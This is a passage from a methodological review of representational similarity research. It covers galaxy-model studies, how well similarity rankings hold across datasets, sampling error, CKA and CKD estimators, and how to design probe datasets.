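Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested the trend itself in astronomy, using images and spectra instead of captions. In *The Platonic Universe*, they compared models from eleven families on galaxies observed with several instruments. They measured a model's competence by how well a linear regression on its representations predicts a galaxy's redshift (a measure of its distance), stellar mass and star formation rate. Only one of the image models had learned substantially from pictures of galaxies.

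Within model families, models of neighbouring sizes were more similar when the larger one predicted these properties better. The rank correlation between mutual kNN similarity and prediction performance was 0.68 to 0.72 on three sky surveys. Across architectures, models that predicted better were also more similar to the other models on average, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.43. CKA showed no such trend.

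Similarity increased with model size in 51 of 69 comparisons outside the DINOv3 family, but in only 9 of 27 within it. The larger DINOv3 models became more like their very large teacher model and less like models from other families. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of the correlations above, so those figures omit the clearest exception to the trend.

Three of the same researchers reached a more cautious conclusion in a later study with others, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan et al., 2026). They gave each of 36 models two observations of the same galaxies, such as an optical and an infrared image, and compared the neighbourhoods. All 139 comparisons showed more agreement than expected by chance, but larger models didn't agree more once the analysis controlled for model family, representation width and survey.

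The two results are compatible, because one concerns performance and the other size. Borrell and colleagues found that agreement between instruments increased with performance even among models of equal size. Duraphe and colleagues also found a relation with performance, but, as with MMLU and GSM8K, it depended on which capability was measured. Models with higher agreement were better at predicting a galaxy's brightness in infrared images, with rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.62 for the two directions of transfer. For a galaxy's apparent size, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.18.

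Agreement about neighbours also didn't make the representations interchangeable. Duraphe and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts redshift from a model's representations of one survey's images. It explained about half of the variance on average within that survey, but when applied to the same model's representations of the other survey, it did worse in every case than guessing the average redshift. Two representations can group the same galaxies together and still encode redshift along different directions.

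### A recurring trend and a preserved ranking

The results on DOCCI and on galaxies show a similar trend on new data. They don't show that the same pairs of models are most alike there. How little a trend says about the ranking follows from a general limit on correlations. If alignment correlates with capability at $r_A$ on one dataset and $r_B$ on another, the correlation between the two sets of alignment scores can be anything in the range

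$$r_Ar_B\pm\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.66 for DOCCI and 0.46 for WIT-1024, this allows any value from −0.36 to 0.97. Even with a positive trend on both datasets, the language models that align best with DINOv3 on DOCCI could be nearly the same as those on Wikipedia, or tend to be different.

Three models that Herbst and colleagues used for comparison provide some direct evidence about the order. Each was trained to match images with text, and the scores measure how closely its image and text representations agree.

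| Model | WIT-1024 | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |

The three models rank in the same order on all three datasets, although SigLIP 2's score is more than three times as high on the other two datasets as on the first. This is a small test because it includes only three models.

Herbst and colleagues also report that shortening the DOCCI captions leaves the order of a larger set of model pairs mostly unchanged. Some of that stability is expected, because the score for two vision models doesn't depend on the captions and same-modality pairs start far ahead. The more informative result is that DINOv2 and DINOv3, paired with text embedding models they were never trained with, score higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2 at every caption length. But CLIP and SigLIP 2 accept only short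 text, so Herbst and colleagues had to split longer captions and average the pieces, which may have put these two models at a disadvantage on the full captions.

A similarity ranking also roughly repeats in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, where Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments. The networks received their images through different vision models. In all five environments, the networks using larger DINOv2 models were most similar to a reference network using the smallest DINOv2, and the one using a ResNet was least similar. This ranking is easy to preserve because the closest networks all used the same family of vision model. Li and colleagues also trained new networks for each environment, so the models changed along with the data.

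Herbst and colleagues have alignment scores for the same 21 language models on WIT-1024, CC3M and DOCCI, but they are missing a simple calculation, the correlation of those scores between datasets. It would show whether the language models closest to DINOv3 on Wikipedia captions are also the closest on CC3M and DOCCI.

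## How should probe data be sampled to support a general claim?

A general claim about model similarity needs several datasets from each kind of input it covers. Using more images from one dataset gives more precise scores for that dataset, but it can't show whether the ranking holds on other datasets.

### Two reasons why rankings disagree

Two datasets may rank model pairs differently because the models really do relate differently on them. But the rankings may also differ because each comes from a limited number of images, and another draw from the same dataset would have given slightly different scores. Suppose a pair's score is the sum of a lasting similarity, an effect of the dataset and an error from using only *n* images. If these are independent and vary across pairs with variances $\tau^2$, $\sigma^2$ and $\varepsilon^2/n$, the expected correlation between two datasets is

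$$\rho_{\text{between}}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2/n}$$

Two separate samples of images from the same dataset share the dataset's effect, so their correlation is higher:

$$\rho_{\text{within}}=\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2/n}$$

The table uses invented values of 0.10 for $\tau$, 0.05 for $\sigma$ and 0.5 for $\varepsilon$, so the typical error is 0.05 with 100 images.

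| Images per sample | Same dataset | Different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

With more images, the same-dataset correlation approaches 1, but the correlation between datasets never rises above 0.80. Dividing the between-dataset correlation by the same-dataset correlation gives 0.80 in every row. (If the two datasets have different same-dataset correlations, one divides by the square root of their product.) Splitting each dataset's images into two samples is therefore an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the datasets themselves.

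### How many images are enough

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues tested whether similarity scores were stable across sample sizes, but not whether the ranking was. They drew 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k. Linear CKA stabilized at 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total, while local CKA, which uses a narrow RBF kernel, needed 30,000. Even at these sizes, local scores varied slightly more than linear ones across 500 repeated draws with six models. They attribute this to the details of particular images.

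Linear CKA scores were stable across draws of ImageNet images, so an unlucky draw probably doesn't explain why ImageNet-1k's results differ from those of other datasets. Each draw used less than 1% of the training images, so the stability wasn't just due to overlap between draws.

However, the check covers only ImageNet and six models, which form 15 of the 2,016 pairs. A dataset of tissue samples might need more or fewer images. Some of the other datasets have fewer than 10,000 images, such as Flowers, whose standard training set has 1,020. Part of the disagreement between small datasets could therefore still be sampling error.

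Small samples also push CKA upward. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the terms that compare an input with itself, which are large in any network and count for more when there are few inputs. The paper proves that no formula can estimate CKA from a finite sample without bias. If the bias differs between model pairs, it can change the ranking.

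Xiong and colleagues therefore study a related measure, the centered kernel distance or CKD. Let $\bar k$ and $\bar h$ be the two networks' centred similarities between inputs. The squared distance is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle\bar k,\bar k\rangle+\langle\bar h,\bar h\rangle-2\langle\bar k,\bar h\rangle$$

CKA divides the last inner product by the sizes of $\bar k$ and $\bar h$, while CKD subtracts. Without the division, an unbiased estimate becomes possible if one leaves out every term in which the same input or the same neuron occurs twice. For *M* inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons, Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimate is less than

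$$C\left[\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2\right],\qquad \epsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

The constant *C* depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can get. Under typical conditions it doesn't grow with the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary, so natural images don't require an enormous sample just because they vary in many ways.

The neuron terms matter when the recorded neurons are a sample, as in a brain. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons per system, $\epsilon$ is 0.003. Using ten times as many inputs lowers it only to 0.0021, while using ten times as many inputs and neurons lowers it to 0.0003. For a claim about two particular network layers, we can record every neuron, so only the inputs are a sample.

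Xiong and colleagues also compared the ranking of distances in small samples with the ranking in the full data, using four trained networks and recordings from three visual areas in each of two monkeys. Samples with about as many images as neurons reproduced the full ranking as well as, or better than, samples with ten times as many images or ten times as many neurons, but not both.

This all assumes that the inputs come from a single distribution. When Xiong and colleagues switched from ImageNet to a different image collection, the error shrank with sample size in much the same way. Similarity was therefore about equally easy to measure on both collections, but its value could still differ between them. The theorem also doesn't cover CKA, and CKD has the drawback of changing when one network's activations are uniformly larger.

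### From these images to new ones

Researchers who compare models with brains often want conclusions that apply to people and stimuli, such as images, that they didn't test. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that treating only the people as a sample can produce false differences between models. They simulated two models that predicted brain activity equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with a smaller selection of those stimuli. One model usually does better on any given selection by luck. With 40 simulated people, tests that ignored the choice of stimuli found a difference in up to 60% of experiments, when the intended rate was 5%. Adding people made the problem worse, because it made the lucky difference easier to detect.

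Adding models to a similarity study makes the correlation more precise for the images tested, which could make a chance result of those particular images look reliable.

The remedy is to bootstrap the stimuli as well, resampling them with replacement and repeating the whole analysis each time. Resampling people and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty, however. Schütt and colleagues show that it counts the measurement noise three times, along with any interaction between particular people and particular stimuli. Their correction combines three bootstraps:

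$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}}=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

For example, suppose people contribute a variance of 4, stimuli 9 and noise 2, for a true total of 15. Resampling only people gives an estimate of 6, resampling only stimuli gives 11, and resampling both gives 19. The formula returns $2(6+11)-19=15$. In their simulations, the formula was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli.

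In a study of similarity rankings, models replace people. Networks usually have no measurement noise, but a model can respond oddly to particular images, which affects the variance in the same way as noise. The correction might need adjusting because Schütt and colleagues average over people, whereas similarity consistency is a correlation over pairs of models. A simulation with known variances would show whether the correction still works.

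Resampling also creates copies, which can distort the scores. Schütt and colleagues leave out the distance between a stimulus and its copy. The CKA between a model and its copy should also be left out, because it is always 1. Duplicates are a particular problem for nearest-neighbour scores. In a bootstrap sample, each image has on average about one duplicate, which is its closest neighbour in both models. With ten neighbours, this adds about 0.1 to mutual kNN, while the highest vision–language score that Huh and colleagues measured was only 0.16. Removing duplicates from the neighbour lists avoids this.

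### From these datasets to new ones

Schütt and colleagues point out that inference from a sample of stimuli generalises only to the population from which the researcher randomly drew them. A study that already includes every case of interest, such as all five fingers in a study of finger movements, doesn't need to generalise further. But the 23 datasets that Ciernik and colleagues used are neither all possible image datasets nor a random sample of them, since most come from a single benchmark.

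We could resample the 23 datasets to see whether the average correlation of 0.756 depends on a few of them. The resulting interval wouldn't apply to images in general, because researchers tend to build benchmarks from images that they can label and that make a good classification task. Blurred pictures, screenshots and photographs of nothing in particular are probably rarer in benchmarks than among the images people take.

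Even without a random sample, it's better to spread the images over several datasets. With the invented values from above, if we estimate a pair's average similarity over a domain using 10,000 images from one dataset, the typical error is 0.050, nearly all of it due to that dataset's peculiarities. If we instead take 1,000 images from each of ten datasets, the error falls to 0.017. This assumes that the ten datasets are independent draws from the domain, so ten subsets of ImageNet would reduce the error much less.

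*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* measures similarity between language models on four text sets of 817 to 1,319 items each. The similarities from mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general text (WikiText) agree relatively poorly. Because the study has at most two datasets per domain, it can't separate the effect of mathematics from the effect of GSM8K in particular.

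Comparing many datasets also requires many tests, some of which will look significant by chance. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026), which examines whether brain representations of semantic categories have the same arrangement across fMRI datasets, corrects its p-values for the number of dataset pairs. Before running the tests, it averages repeated recordings of the same picture so that pictures with more recordings don't get more weight. Near-duplicate images in a probe dataset need similar treatment.

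### Agreement on single images

CKA and RSA give one similarity score for a whole dataset. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, score each image by how similarly a group of models represents it. They rotate every model's vectors to fit a common template, update the template to the average of the rotated vectors, and repeat until the template stops changing. This gives each model a fixed rotation into a shared space. An image's agreement score is the average cosine similarity between the models' rotated vectors for that image.

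Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet images and scored 5,000 others. They did this for many pools of models, such as ResNets, vision transformers, self-supervised models and mixed groups, and calculated the correlation between the image scores of every two pools. Different pools largely gave high scores to the same images, while pools of untrained networks gave mostly unrelated scores. The researchers then repeated the scoring on THINGS, a collection of over 26,000 object photographs, without refitting the rotations. The resulting table of correlations between pools had a correlation of about 0.99 with the table from ImageNet.

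This suggests that the pattern of which pools have difficulty with the same images hardly changes between the two datasets. It is weaker evidence about similarity rankings in general, because THINGS and ImageNet both consist of photographs of objects, where we expect rankings to hold best. The pools also overlap. ResNet-34, for example, belongs to the ResNets, the small models, the supervised models and one of the mixed groups. Pools that share models will have related scores on any dataset, which helps to preserve the pattern.

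Saha and colleagues scored bird images using rotations fitted only on birds, and these scores correlated highly with those from rotations fitted on all categories. But when they fitted the rotations on everything except birds, the scores for birds were largely unrelated to the earlier ones. The same happened with animals as a whole. They conclude that the method doesn't generalise reliably to images far from those used for fitting.

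A likely reason is that a model's representations hardly vary along some directions unless the images include birds. Without birds, many rotations of those directions fit equally well, so the procedure can't find the right one. An image's score therefore depends on the images used for the alignment, but unlike with CKA, it doesn't depend on the other images in the test. A study that uses this method should fit the rotations on images from every domain to be scored.

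The mix of images within a dataset also matters, because the image scores show high agreement on typical, uncluttered pictures and low agreement on ambiguous or unusual ones. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) finds a related pattern among CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer. It measures how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours in the ImageNet training set CLIP shares with each of the other two models. Linear classifiers on the three models were all correct for 24.1% of images with an average overlap below 10%, compared with 68.3% of images with an overlap of at least 40%. If a curator removes ambiguous or unusual images, the remaining dataset will probably make models look more alike than they are on ordinary images.

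### Images chosen to separate models

Researchers can also look for the awkward pictures deliberately. Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, collected 1,355 vision models and searched for natural images on which their answers differ most. If $T_{ij}$ models out of $n_i$ assign image *i* to category *j*, the agreement on that image is

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_j T_{ij}^2-n_i}{n_i(n_i-1)}$$

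Agreement on an image is the probability that two models picked at random give the same answer. If six of ten models answer "dog" and four answer "wolf", agreement is 42/90, or 0.47. Cheung and colleagues selected the 1,000 images with the lowest agreement from the ImageNet validation set and did the same for ObjectNet, a harder test set. Models at many levels of accuracy agreed less on these images than on the full sets. Even the most accurate models disagreed on some ObjectNet images.

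A smaller experiment in the same work compares representations instead of answers. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring parts of an image, while attention layers can relate distant parts directly. Cheung and colleagues therefore made artificial images of squares at random distances from each other and computed CKA for 100 convolutional and 100 attention models. CKA separated the two types much better on these images than on ImageNet. Whether architecture appears to matter can therefore depend on whether the images test what the architectures do differently.

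*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports a similar effect with faces. It compares 16 layers from each of six models on randomly sampled faces and on pairs of faces optimised to make the models disagree. On the optimised pairs, each model's layers cluster together, clearly separated from the layers of every other model.

Images chosen because models disagree on them are useful for finding out how models differ, but not for estimating how similar the models usually are. Choosing images this way lowers agreement and may also change the similarity ranking. Researchers should report results for these images separately from those for a representative sample. They should also choose the images using one set of models and test a different set on them, because the original models will disagree on some images only by chance.

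### A concrete design

Suppose we want to claim that the similarity ranking of vision models holds for everyday objects, animals and plants, street scenes, satellite images and microscope images. We should write down these five target domains, along with the models, layers and similarity measures, before computing any scores. Otherwise we might be tempted to call a dataset unusual only after seeing that it gives a different ranking.

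For each domain, we list the available datasets, remove those that reuse another's images, and draw four at random. The resulting 20 datasets form 30 pairs within domains and 160 pairs across domains. From each dataset we take two separate samples of 10,000 images, or split it in half if it has fewer than 20,000. With 64 models, this means processing about 25.6 million images, roughly as much computation as running 20 models once over the ImageNet training set. For local CKA, the samples should be larger.

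We would then report several results, since no single number covers every use of a similarity score:

- the scores themselves, and how much they change between datasets;
- Pearson and Spearman correlations for two samples of one dataset, for two datasets in one domain, and for datasets in different domains;
- how many of the 20 most similar pairs on one dataset are also among the top 20 on another (of 2,016 pairs, chance would give 0.2);
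- how often each model keeps its closest partner.

Many of the top 20 pairs will be two sizes of the same model, which are likely to stay similar on almost any data. The last two results are therefore more informative if we also calculate them without pairs from the same family.

We estimate uncertainty by resampling whole model families, the images within each dataset, and the datasets within each domain. Adding another OpenCLIP model to the image–text group would do little to narrow its interval, but adding a few models from other developers would help much more.

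The three kinds of correlation then show how general the claim can be. The models and measures are the same in all of these invented outcomes.

| Same dataset | Same domain | Different domains | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 | The ranking largely holds across the five domains |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.55 | The ranking holds within a domain, which the claim must name |
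| 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.55 | The ranking belongs to individual datasets |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | The samples are too small to tell |

In the last row, the correlations between datasets are as low as in the third, but two samples from the same dataset agree hardly any better. Differences between the datasets therefore don't explain the low correlations, and researchers should collect more images before drawing conclusions about domains.
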